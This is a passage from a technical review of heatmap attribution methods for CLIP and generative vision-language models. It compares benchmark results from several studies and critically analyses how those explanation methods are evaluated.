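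LeGrad leaves out the attention values and averages only the gradients, over $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$E = \frac{1}{HL}\sum_{l,h} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{l,h}},$$

where $A_{l,h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$. A patch gets a high score if more attention to it would raise the similarity. That differs from having contributed to the similarity. A patch that receives almost no attention gets almost no credit from relevance propagation, but LeGrad can still rank it near the top.

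*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared LeGrad and three versions of Grad-CAM with methods of two other kinds. Score-CAM keeps one of the encoder's feature maps at a time, measures how similar the resulting image vector is to the caption, and uses that similarity, rather than gradients, to weight the map. This takes 3,072 runs per heatmap for the version of CLIP that Schneider used. A variant called gScoreCAM tries only some of the maps and needs about 300 runs.

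CLIP Surgery needs one forward pass and no gradients, but it changes the encoder during that pass by modifying the attention step and adding a second path through the network. Its heatmap therefore comes from a computation that CLIP doesn't carry out when it matches a picture with a caption. Schneider advises reading the heatmap as an approximation of the model's attention, not as a full account of what contributed to the output.

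### Saints, snakes and bounding boxes

Schneider tested the seven methods on paintings, which differ from the photographs that dominate CLIP's training data. In two datasets, IconArt and ArtDL, people had drawn boxes around figures and symbols. IconArt has ten classes, such as "angel" and "Saint Sebastian", and ArtDL has 59, mostly saints and their attributes. Each method produced a heatmap for each class name. The predicted box was the smallest one around the largest connected area above a brightness threshold. It counted as correct if its intersection over union with the marked box reached 0.3 or, on a stricter count, 0.5.

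| Method | ArtDL, 0.3 | ArtDL, 0.5 | IconArt, 0.3 | IconArt, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3% | 30.2% | 28.8% | 14.8% |
| LeGrad | 43.8% | 25.5% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2% | 17.3% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| Score-CAM | 35.6% | 16.7% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 7.0% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| LayerCAM | 24.8% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.2% | 11.7% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

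These are best-case figures because Schneider used the threshold at which each method scored highest. Even so, the original Grad-CAM produced an acceptable box around the object in about a quarter of cases on one dataset and a seventh on the other.

Object size explains some of the low scores. On ArtDL, with the looser criterion, CLIP Surgery found 75% of large objects and 21% of small ones. Small objects, which cover at most 1% of the picture, make up 46% of the objects in IconArt and 19% of those in ArtDL. But size can't account for Grad-CAM's results, since Grad-CAM did worse on ArtDL's large objects (28%) than on its medium-sized ones (39%).

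Another possible explanation is that CLIP hasn't learned the concepts. Schneider argues that no heatmap can recover what the model doesn't encode, and gives the thieves crucified beside Christ as an example. Given the prompt "thief" and a *Calvary* by Antonello da Messina, Score-CAM weakly marked both men and LeGrad marked only the feet of one. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no transferable concept of a thief. That may be right, but an unreliable method would produce the same incoherent heatmaps from a model that had learned the concept well.

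Comparing the methods helps a little to separate the two possibilities. Six of the seven ran on the same version of CLIP, with a convolutional image encoder, and CLIP Surgery found nearly twice as many objects there as Grad-CAM did. The network therefore held more information about where things are than Grad-CAM revealed, though the boxes can't show whether CLIP used that information to compute the similarity. LeGrad's second place is harder to interpret because it ran on a different version of CLIP, built on a transformer. Schneider didn't test an image classifier on the same paintings, so the figures rank the methods on CLIP but don't show that CLIP is harder to explain than a classifier.

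### The cat that isn't there

Box tests of this kind use only prompts that name something in the picture, so a method that always highlighted the most prominent object, whatever the prompt, would score rather well. Bilgiç and colleagues describe this kind of fault in heatmap methods, which often highlight the dog when given a photograph of a dog and the word "cat".

Their explanation comes from the geometry of the text vectors. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the vectors for "dog" and "cat", each of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. We can split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

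$$t_B = \cos\theta\; t_A + t_{B\perp A}.$$

If the heatmap $V$ depends linearly on the text vector, it splits the same way,

$$V_B = \cos\theta\; V_A + V_{B\perp A},$$

so the heatmap for "cat" contains a scaled copy of the heatmap for "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues call this copy a ghost signal. To see how large it might be, they computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The lowest value was 0.10 and the mean was 0.59, so no pair was at right angles.

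The split holds algebraically for any two vectors, and the remainder $V_{B\perp A}$ may be negative over the dog and cancel the copy, so the argument does not show that a dog will light up for "cat". That has to be measured for each method and picture. Linearity holds for LeGrad as written above, because the similarity and its gradients are linear in the text vector. It fails for relevance propagation, which sets negative values to zero and multiplies layers together, so there the result is at best an approximation.

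A heatmap that marks a dog for the prompt "cat" can be correct. Dogs and cats both have fur, four legs and a tail, and if those features raise the similarity to "cat", the heatmap correctly shows why the score is as high as it is. Bilgiç and colleagues, however, say that such an explanation hallucinates, because it highlights a region unrelated to the prompt. The user probably wanted to know what in the image favours "cat" over "dog". Answering that requires a different target score, much like the difference between two logits for a generative model.

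As a remedy, Bilgiç and colleagues propose orthogonal semantic projection, which in effect changes the target in this way. The user lists distracting words. The procedure picks the one whose vector is most strongly correlated with the prompt's, removes that direction from the prompt's vector, and repeats with the next, so that the remainder is orthogonal to every distractor it selected. It then rescales the remainder to length 1 and computes the heatmap from it.

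Some invented numbers show how much this can remove. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", and the cosine between the two words is 0.6. After the projection, the similarity with "cat" is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.6 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}} = \frac{0.07}{0.8} \approx 0.09.$$

Before rescaling, 0.18 of the original 0.25 lay along the direction of "dog", and the new heatmap explains the remaining 0.07. This heatmap may well be more useful, but it doesn't explain CLIP's original score, and it depends on which distractors the user thought of.

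### Same predictions, different heatmaps

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found a related problem in ordinary classification layers. They took pretrained encoders, CLIP's image encoder among them, froze their parameters, and trained a small layer on top to sort photographs into classes. The usual training objective for such a layer, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between class scores. If we add the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights $w_k$ of every class $k$, then for an image with encoder output $a$ each score rises by the same amount, and the probabilities stay as they were:

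$$\frac{e^{(w_c + \Delta w)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k + \Delta w)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot a}}.$$

A heatmap for a raw score can change a great deal while the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for "Pomeranian" and 3 for "Chihuahua", which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the whole 5 comes from the dog. If a tennis ball in the image adds 4 to both scores, they become 9 and 7. The probabilities don't change, but a heatmap for the raw score of "Pomeranian" now gives the ball 4/9 of the credit.

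Gairola and colleagues built two such layers and measured the effect with mosaics of photographs from different classes. The score is the share of a heatmap's positive values that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. An evenly spread heatmap would score 25% on a mosaic of four photographs. With LRP, which passes relevance backwards layer by layer, one layer scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%, although their predictions were identical for every input.

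Training with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes/no decision, removes the ambiguity because adding the same amount to every score now makes the predictions worse. This raised the LRP score on CLIP's image encoder from 19% to 51%. Three encoders trained on unlabelled pictures gained 18 to 40 percentage points. On vision transformers other than CLIP, Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation method gained 4 to 16 points, while classifier accuracy changed by about one point or less. Grad-CAM improved consistently only on networks designed to be easier to interpret.

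A heatmap that seems to explain CLIP may therefore get much of its appearance from a layer that someone else added later. The same mathematics applies when CLIP is used normally, with caption vectors in place of class weights. A component shared by all the caption vectors shifts every similarity equally, so it can't change which caption scores highest, but it does affect every caption's heatmap. The figures from Bilgiç and colleagues suggest that this component is large. If vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.59, their mean has a length of about 0.77. Most ImageNet classes are unrelated, so much of the overlap probably comes from what all class names have in common as text, not from related meanings. Subtracting the average caption vector before computing a heatmap would remove the shared component without changing the order of the captions.

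### CLIP without its text encoder

The broadest comparison of classifiers with CLIP comes from Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They ran 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. They discarded CLIP's text encoder and explained only the image encoder. The study therefore tests how heatmap methods cope with features that CLIP learned from captions, but not how a heatmap responds to a caption's wording or whether it leaks from one prompt to another. The class scores must also come from something other than a comparison with text at run time, and Gairola and colleagues' experiments show that this choice can matter a great deal.

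Two of the six measures are labelled "localization", but they work like insertion tests, restoring the highest-scoring parts of a blurred picture and tracking the model's output. Neither compares the heatmap with regions marked by people.

Across all the datasets, the top-ranked method was SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and occlusion hides parts of it. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is safe to use on every architecture. They suggest that occlusion works better on CLIP than gradient methods do because CLIP's training, which rewards matching images to texts, leaves its gradients poorly aligned with the boundaries between classes.

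The detailed results give a less dramatic picture. On the ImageNet photographs, the insertion scores (higher is better) were as follows:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.384 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.406 | 0.360 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.397 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.404 | 0.298 |
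| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.173 |

The scores can't be compared between columns because they depend on each model's initial confidence. The rankings within each column are more informative, and the same three methods rank highest on all three models. Grad-CAM also had the worst deletion score of all 11 methods on both ResNet-50 and CLIP. So for everyday photographs, Grad-CAM had the same known strengths and weaknesses on CLIP's image encoder as on a convolutional classifier.

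Guided Backpropagation scored twice as high as the plain gradient on ResNet-50, but exactly the same as the plain gradient on the two transformers. The method changes how gradients pass backwards through ReLU steps. These transformers use a different function instead of ReLU, so the method probably had nothing to change, though it still ran without an error and returned a heatmap.

The overall rankings deserve less trust. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP to training because, they say, both models have the same architecture, with 32-by-32-pixel patches. But the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists a ViT-Base with 16-by-16 patches, and medical versions of the models from different sources. The two "localization" measures have identical values for every method on ImageNet, so the average rank in effect counts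 one measurement twice. The main table also ranks SmoothGrad first for CLIP on ImageNet, with an average rank of 2.83, while the supplement ranks it fifth, with an average of 5.50.

Foundation models are also much larger than the classifiers on which the methods were developed. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether size alone makes a difference. They trained or fine-tuned 11 image classifiers, from 7 million to 303 million parameters, and compared heatmaps from five methods with regions people had outlined in pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. Of 90 statistical tests between smaller and larger models in the same family, 42 found a difference, and the largest model scored best in only 11. Most of the differences were small. The result is evidence against heatmaps improving with scale,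 but only within this size range. None of the models takes text, and some of CLIP's relatives are far larger.

### Thirty-three viewers and seven paintings

Schneider also asked people to judge the heatmaps in an online study in the summer of 2025. The 33 participants were recruited at the universities of Munich and Göttingen, and most had only a basic knowledge of art history. They looked at seven paintings, each with two prompts, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched" for Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. For each prompt, they marked the relevant region with the mouse, then ranked the heatmaps of all seven methods, shown in random order, by how well they matched that region. Because 38% of the participants gave incomplete answers, Schneider filled in the missing ranks with a statistical model rather than exclude these participants.

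CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Score-CAM ranked highest, followed closely by gScoreCAM, and the three versions of Grad-CAM ranked lowest. Participants with more expertise slightly preferred LeGrad, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Agreement among participants varied widely between prompts. Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake, but 0.28 for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres and 0.13 for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. Schneider attributes this to the concepts, arguing that people agree more about things with clear edges than about abstractions. The other prompts fit this explanation less well. Agreement was only 0.33 for "sword" and 0.39 for "convex mirror", both solid objects, but 0.59 for "thief", the prompt that produced incoherent heatmaps. People may also disagree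 because several heatmaps are equally good or equally bad.

Some of the participants' marks were wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. In a painting by Petrus Christus, few noticed the red wedding girdle hanging over the edge of the goldsmith's counter, and many marked the belt around the woman's hips instead, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted the girdle would have scored lower against their marks.

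The methods ranked in much the same order as in the test with boxes, and Schneider takes this as evidence that a small study can replace a large benchmark. It probably can for ranking methods. But the two tests are not independent evidence of faithfulness, because both favour methods whose heatmaps match where people think the object is.

Selvaraju and colleagues asked viewers to name the object that each classifier heatmap depicted, a task with a right answer. A comparable test for CLIP would show people heatmaps and ask them to predict which caption CLIP will score highest for a new picture. Schneider's participants made no predictions about CLIP, so we can't tell from their rankings whether any of the seven methods would have helped them make such predictions.

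### Evidence outside the outline

Cedro and Chlebus used pneumothorax X-rays in which a doctor had outlined the area where air had collected around the lung. Most of the classifiers did fairly well, scoring an X-ray with the condition higher than one without it at least 80% of the time. But their heatmaps barely overlapped the outlined areas. For an outline containing $K$ pixels, Cedro and Chlebus measured the share of the heatmap's $K$ brightest pixels that fell inside it, which was between 1% and 3%. They suggest that the models may have relied on something elsewhere in the image.

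They also note that the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image on average. Pixels chosen at random would therefore fall inside the outline about 1.4% of the time. Integrated Gradients scored 1.8% to 3.2%, or 1.3 to 2.3 times chance. On the pet photographs, where the outlines cover 29.7% of the image, its higher scores of 33% to 36% were only 1.1 to 1.2 times chance. Grad-CAM was also limited by its coarse grid, since on these ResNets one cell covers about 2% of the image, more than the average outline. The low scores could therefore mean that the models relied on the wrong part of the image, or that the heatmaps were too coarse or noisy to show that they relied on the right one.

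Even a correct heatmap scores badly whenever the model relied on something outside the object's outline, as with the car that a network recognises by its road. A model might detect a pneumothorax from the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and CLIP might match a painting with "Saint Sebastian" because of the column behind him. To tell whether such a heatmap is right, a researcher has to know which region drives the model's answer, and the object's outline doesn't show that.

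## Deletion and insertion tests on models that generate text

Deletion and insertion tests hide or restore regions in the order of their scores, and they need no outline. A heatmap that marks the chest drain gets full credit if the model relied on the drain. Most of the evidence that attribution methods can work on generative vision-language models comes from these two tests.

### Scoring an answer that stays fixed

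With a generative model, the researchers first have the model answer a question about the intact photograph. They then pair that same answer with each altered photograph and record the probability the model gives each token of the answer, without having it generate a new one.

A fixed answer keeps much of its probability even when the image is removed, because its later words can be predicted from the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested three very different attribution methods on LLaVA-1.5, using visual questions from MMVP. When they scored whole answers, the methods' insertion scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 and their deletion scores from 0.75 to 0.77. When they counted only the tokens affected by masking the image, insertion scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 and deletion scores from 0.50 to 0.60.

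A random ranking gives a useful reference point. Let $V$ be the set of all $N$ regions, $P_r$ the first $r$ regions in a ranking, and $f$ the average probability of the chosen tokens. The two scores are then approximately

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} f(P_r), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} f(V \setminus P_r).$$

If the ranking is random, $P_r$ is a random set of $r$ regions, and the remaining regions are a random set of $N - r$. Across all values of $r$, both scores average over the same kinds of sets, so they are practically equal if both tests fill the hidden regions in the same way. Insertion minus deletion therefore measures how much better than chance a ranking is, whereas either score alone depends heavily on how predictable the answer was.

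### Attention and gradients for a whole response

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) makes three changes to the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues so that it can explain an answer of several sentences.

Within a layer, GLIMPSE doesn't average the attention heads equally but gives more weight to heads whose attention is concentrated where the gradient is positive. Across layers, it multiplies each layer's combined matrix $E_\ell$ by a weight $\alpha_\ell$, which grows with the size of the layer's gradients and with its depth, and accumulates

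$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)\,R.$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ sum to 1 over all layers, so links within a single layer contribute most of a region's score, and chains through many layers contribute less.

The remaining change concerns the words of the answer. Each token $t$ has its own map $R(t, \cdot)$ over the image, and GLIMPSE adds these maps with weights

$$\beta_t \propto p_t\, a_t,$$

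where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ the average relevance of the prompt to that token. In one example the model lists the contents of some dishes and wrongly includes noodles. It wrote "noodles" with low confidence, so the word hardly affects the combined map. Shen counts this as an advantage. For someone looking for hallucinations it's a drawback, because the combined map plays down the very word they need to check, and they have to look at the separate map for that word.

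Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using open-ended questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset in which people marked the parts of each picture relevant to a question. The scores below are the log-likelihood of the model's answer, rescaled so that the intact picture scores 1 and a fully blurred one scores 0, then averaged over the first 5% or 30% of patches. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

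| Method | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.975 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
| Relevance propagation, all layers | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Relevance propagation, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
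| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers without using gradients, did badly, as did relevance propagation through all layers. Restricting propagation to the last 12 layers helped considerably, which suggests that noise builds up over the many layers of a large language model. GLIMPSE relies on its depth weights for the same reason. Without them, the rank correlation between its heatmaps and human attention fell from 0.25 to −0.17. So a method that gave usable heatmaps on CLIP also ran on Qwen, but it needed retuning to produce good rankings.

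Maps drawn by people beat every method in every column, although those people knew nothing about Qwen. The model and the people may have needed the same evidence to answer the questions. Or the test may mainly measure whether a map covers the things the question is about, so a method could score well by finding those things without revealing anything specific to the model. Both explanations are probably partly true. Shen treats the human maps as a reference standard, which assumes the first explanation, but also shows cases where that assumption fails. When the question was what type of tennis court a photograph showed, people marked the player, while GLIMPSE marked the clay and the lines, and the model answered correctly.

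On the same dataset, Xing and colleagues, who adapted the mask-optimising method IGOS++ to free-text answers, found a rank correlation of −0.20 between their heatmaps and human attention, whereas Shen's GLIMPSE reached +0.25. Shen suspects that the negative figure comes from an objective that favours small scattered areas, but the two studies used different models and possibly different questions. Neither figure should count as a finding about which parts of an image such models use until someone has used both methods to explain the same answers.

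GLIMPSE also scores the words of the question, so it covers more of the input than most methods do. But the deletion and insertion tests altered only the picture, and Shen gives no comparable test of the word scores.

### Reading the word off the image

Another family of methods looks at the vectors inside the language model. At each image position $i$ the model holds a vector $z_i$. The matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its last vector into scores for the next token, works on $z_i$ as well. For a token with vocabulary index $k$, the heatmap value is

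$$a_i = [W_U z_i]_k.$$

A high value means that the vector at image position $i$ would push the model towards "racket" if the model wrote a word from there. But the model writes only from the last position of the text, and it may not have used position $i$ to do so. These methods therefore need a deletion test even more than others do, to show whether a region with a high value had any effect on the answer.

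Yi Li and colleagues introduced the token activation map (TAM) in 2025. It uses this reading and tries to subtract the influence of earlier words. Liang and colleagues refined both the reading and the subtraction.

An object that straddles several patches can show up in the map as scattered bright cells. Evidence recomposition, a refinement of the reading, addresses this by averaging three maps for the same word. Each map is computed from the photograph at a different size (50%, 75% or 100%), so the patch grid divides the object differently each time.

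Predictive context residualization handles the earlier words. For every word before the target, the method compares the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point with its 50 most likely tokens at the target. The less the two lists overlap, the more weight the earlier word's map gets in a combined context map $c$. The method then finds the multiple of $c$ that best fits the target's map $a$, subtracts it and keeps what is positive:

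$$\beta = \frac{a \cdot c}{c \cdot c}, \qquad \text{result} = \max(0,\; a - \beta c).$$

A final filter smooths out isolated peaks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the map for "racket" is 0.9 on the racket, 0.5 on the player's face and 0.4 on the grass, and the context map is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 on the same regions. Then $\beta$ is about 0.95, and the subtraction leaves 0.71 on the racket. The face and the grass fall below zero and disappear, as intended. But the word before "racket" may be "tennis", and its map may well highlight the racket too. If the context map is instead 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, then $\beta$ is about 1.23, and the racket disappears while the face and the grass remain.

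Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction distorts the result when the target's evidence and the context overlap. For object words in photo captions, they found that it removed 83% of the heatmap's total value outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the value inside.

Together, the refinements still improved the deletion results. On Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, hiding the top 10% of pixels cut the probability of an object word by a factor of 3.3 with the refined method, 2.6 with TAM and 2.4 with CAM, the method that Grad-CAM is based on. On InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters, the factors were 3.5, 2.9 and 1.1. The refined method also had the best insertion scores on all four models tested. These tests don't show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction, because Liang and colleagues compared versions with and without it only by how well the maps matched outlines.

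They also compared the other classic methods only against object outlines. On photo captions by Qwen2-VL, the average intersection over union between heatmap and object was 20% for Grad-CAM++, 10% for each of two versions of LRP, 27% for TAM and 29% for the refined method. LRP's low scores could mean that it was unfaithful or that it faithfully marked something other than the object.

### Searching for the regions

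EAGLE, the greedy region search of Chen and colleagues, doesn't use the model's internals. At each step it adds the region that most raises the score

$$F(S) = \sum_i p_i(S) + \sum_i \big(1 - p_i(V \setminus S)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of regions chosen so far and $p_i(S)$ is the probability of the $i$-th chosen token when only those regions are visible. The first sum is large if $S$ is sufficient for the answer, and the second if $S$ is necessary.

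They compared it with TAM, with Xing and colleagues' version of IGOS++, and with LLaVA-CAM, a smoothed relative of Grad-CAM. For captions of MSCOCO photographs by LLaVA-1.5, the insertion scores were 0.530 for LLaVA-CAM, 0.529 for IGOS++ and 0.597 for EAGLE, and the deletion scores 0.532, 0.517 and 0.455. Subtracting deletion from insertion makes the results easier to read, since a random ranking would score about zero:

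| Method | LLaVA-1.5, whole caption | LLaVA-1.5, object words | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whole caption | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, object words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| IGOS++ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| TAM | – | −0.03 | – | 0.26 |
| EAGLE | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

TAM explains one token at a time, so it has no scores for whole captions. LLaVA-CAM, the method in the table closest to the original Grad-CAM, produced heatmaps for both models, but in this test it ranked regions no better than chance.

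TAM did well on Qwen and failed on LLaVA. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TAM's dependence on internal activations, and note that it performs well only on stronger models. Liang and colleagues' localisation results don't fit that explanation. In their tests, TAM overlapped objects about equally well on LLaVA-1.5 (28%) and Qwen2-VL (27%). In Chen and colleagues' tests, TAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box 18% of the time on LLaVA and 54% on Qwen. Both groups used MSCOCO captions. Their measures and Qwen versions differed, but the contrast is large enough to suggest one of the results depends on a detail such as which layer the software read.

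EAGLE also measures how much a word depends on the picture versus the preceding text. As the search restores regions of the picture in order, EAGLE records the word's probability at each step, then adds up the differences between each probability and the lowest one. If the probabilities over four steps are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.8. If the probability stays at 0.9, the total is 0, and EAGLE attributes the word to learned language patterns.

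This definition has a gap because the steps begin with the first restored region rather than the empty picture. A word might have a probability of 0.1 without the picture, jump to 0.9 when the first region is restored, and stay there. Its total would also be 0, even though it depends heavily on the picture. Starting from the empty picture would fix this.

### The same tests on classifiers

Some adapted methods clearly fail on generative models, but the originals may have been just as weak on classifiers. Results from Gu and colleagues allow a comparison, because they ran several methods on both image classification and POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. They divided each picture into 64 regions. The table again shows insertion minus deletion. The two classification columns cover photographs that the model classified correctly.

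| Method | ResNet-101 classifier | CLIP (ResNet-101) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, POPE | LLaVA-1.5 7B, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.09 | 0.13 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.37 | 0.34 | – | – |
| LLaVA-CAM | – | – | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| IGOS++ | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Greedy search | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Besides greedy search, IGOS++ is the only method with results on both image classifiers and generative models, and it loses most of its advantage over chance on the generative models. The exact differences deserve little weight, because they also depend on how much changes to the image can change the answer's probability. Greedy search shows that the probability can change a lot, so this limit doesn't explain the loss. The choice of token can't explain it either, since these are yes/no questions.

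None of these deletion tests on text-generating models included RISE, occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. The poor results for classic methods on generative models therefore cover only the Grad-CAM family, attention maps, relevance propagation and IGOS++. RISE did far better than IGOS++ on both classifiers, and it should transfer easily because it needs only a score from the model.

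### What it means to repair an answer

A greedy search can miss the best set of ten regions, because two regions may matter only in combination. There are about 150 billion ways to choose ten regions out of 64, too many to try. TRACE, the mask-sampling method of Gu and colleagues, draws 32 masks in each of five rounds, favours regions that recur in the seven best masks, and returns the best of the roughly 160 masks it tried.

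Gu and colleagues also tested TRACE on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, such as by saying "yes" when asked about an object that wasn't in the image, and set the target score to the probability of the correct answer. They used TRACE to search for ten regions that favoured that answer, then showed the model only those regions and asked again. They counted an answer as repaired if the model now got it right, which happened in 255 of 270 cases (94.44%) for Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and 288 of 300 (96.00%) for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion.

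This procedure helps diagnose a mistake that somebody has already found, but calling it "repair" overstates what it does. The model doesn't change, so it will make the same mistake the next time it is given the whole photograph. The procedure also can't correct answers in use, because it searches for regions that produce the correct answer and so needs that answer in advance.

The percentages are less impressive when compared with those of the weaker methods. For LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, Gu and colleagues revealed regions in the order of the heatmap and counted a repair if the answer was right at any point. LLaVA-CAM repaired 70% of Qwen's wrong answers and 68% of LLaVA's, and IGOS++ repaired 73% and 70%. Yet on the same RePOPE questions, insertion minus deletion for these two methods was between −0.02 and 0.01, which is what a random ranking would give. So it seems that one can repair roughly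 70% of the wrong answers by revealing parts of the photograph in a more or less arbitrary order and stopping when the answer is right, compared with 99% for greedy search under the same stopping rule.

TRACE tries about 160 masks and applies only the one that gives the correct answer the highest probability. This is not necessarily stricter than testing a ranking of 64 regions, which gives only 64 chances to find a mask that makes the correct answer likely.

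False "yes" answers may be especially easy to correct by masking. Chen and colleagues describe a photograph in which LLaVA mistook a surfboard for a snowboard. A mask that keeps ten regions hides about five sixths of the picture. If it hides the surfboard, "no" is the natural answer whatever the visible regions contain, so those regions don't explain much. Chen and colleagues' own version of the experiment is more informative here because it removes as few regions as possible until the answer changes. It identified the surfboard, so the user can see what the model had confused with a snowboard.

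The repair tables of Gu and colleagues lack an important control, which would run the same search on questions the model answered correctly, with the wrong answer as the target. If TRACE could turn 95% of these right answers into wrong ones with ten regions, its success in repairing wrong answers would show mainly that masks can steer the model.

### Search methods and their own yardstick

EAGLE's large lead has an awkward explanation. Suppose the test restores and removes the same regions that the search used, with the same fill. Adding up the search objective over a complete ranking, for $n$ chosen tokens and $N$ regions, gives

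$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} F(P_r) = nN\,\big(1 + \mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del}\big).$$

The tables above rank the methods by the difference between their insertion and deletion scores. Apart from constants, this is the quantity EAGLE is designed to maximise, whereas Grad-CAM was not optimised for it.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues makes it possible to see how much this matters. They ran EAGLE on Qwen2.5-VL captions with only half of its objective at a time:

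| Version | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, both halves | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| EAGLE, sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| EAGLE, necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |

When EAGLE's search looks only for sufficient regions, and so does not optimise for deletion, its deletion score is worse than that of IGOS++. EAGLE still beats IGOS++ on insertion when it looks only for necessary regions and does not optimise for insertion, but its lead shrinks to less than half.

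The search results still have some independent support. On object words in LLaVA's captions, EAGLE's top-ranked point fell inside the object's box 81% of the time, compared with 66% for IGOS++, even though the search objective doesn't use boxes. If the search only exploited quirks in how the model handles masked pictures, it probably wouldn't land on the object so often.

Gu and colleagues' more basic reply is that anyone who presents a heatmap as evidence of what the model relied on should change the picture and check whether the answer changes, because looking plausible doesn't make a heatmap evidence. On this view, a search that measures the effects of such changes as it runs is doing what faithfulness requires, so its high score is not suspicious.

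A search does establish by measurement that these ten regions, with everything else filled in this way, produce this answer. A Grad-CAM heatmap offers no such guarantee. But users usually want to know what produced the answer to the whole photograph. In the repair experiments, the model gives one answer to the photograph and the opposite answer to a sixth of it, so its behaviour on a well-chosen fragment can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer to the whole photograph.

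### Fragments and mask sizes

Fragments on a plain background are rare in training data, and a search selects from billions of them. Some may produce the target answer because the mask itself created an odd shape or edge. Liang and colleagues limit their main comparison to masks of 10% to 30% of the picture because unnatural fills and saturated scores could dominate the result with larger masks.

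Even among small masks, mask size can change how the methods rank. In Shen's insertion tests, raw attention scored 0.081 over the first 5% of patches, compared with −0.005 for relevance propagation through the last 12 layers. Over the first 30%, relevance propagation through those layers scored higher, at 0.321 compared with 0.249. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation through all layers also changed places.

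The size of the mask affects which regions the explanation includes, as well as its score. Gu and colleagues ran TRACE on CLIP with different numbers of regions to keep. The best eight regions from a ten-region mask shared only 46% of their members with TRACE's eight-region mask, and the best four from a sixteen-region mask shared only 28% with its four-region mask. Two random sets would share about 12% and 6%, so the masks overlap more than chance would predict, but a user who asks for two more regions still gets a noticeably different explanation. Presumably many sets of regions are sufficient for the same answer, and TRACE returns one of them.

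A fairer comparison would mask the picture one way to choose regions and another way to score them. For example, the researcher could choose regions using a grey fill, then score them using a blurred fill or patches from other photographs, with the picture divided along different lines. If EAGLE and TRACE still led, it would be much harder to attribute their lead to how they masked the picture.

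## Tests in which the right answer is known

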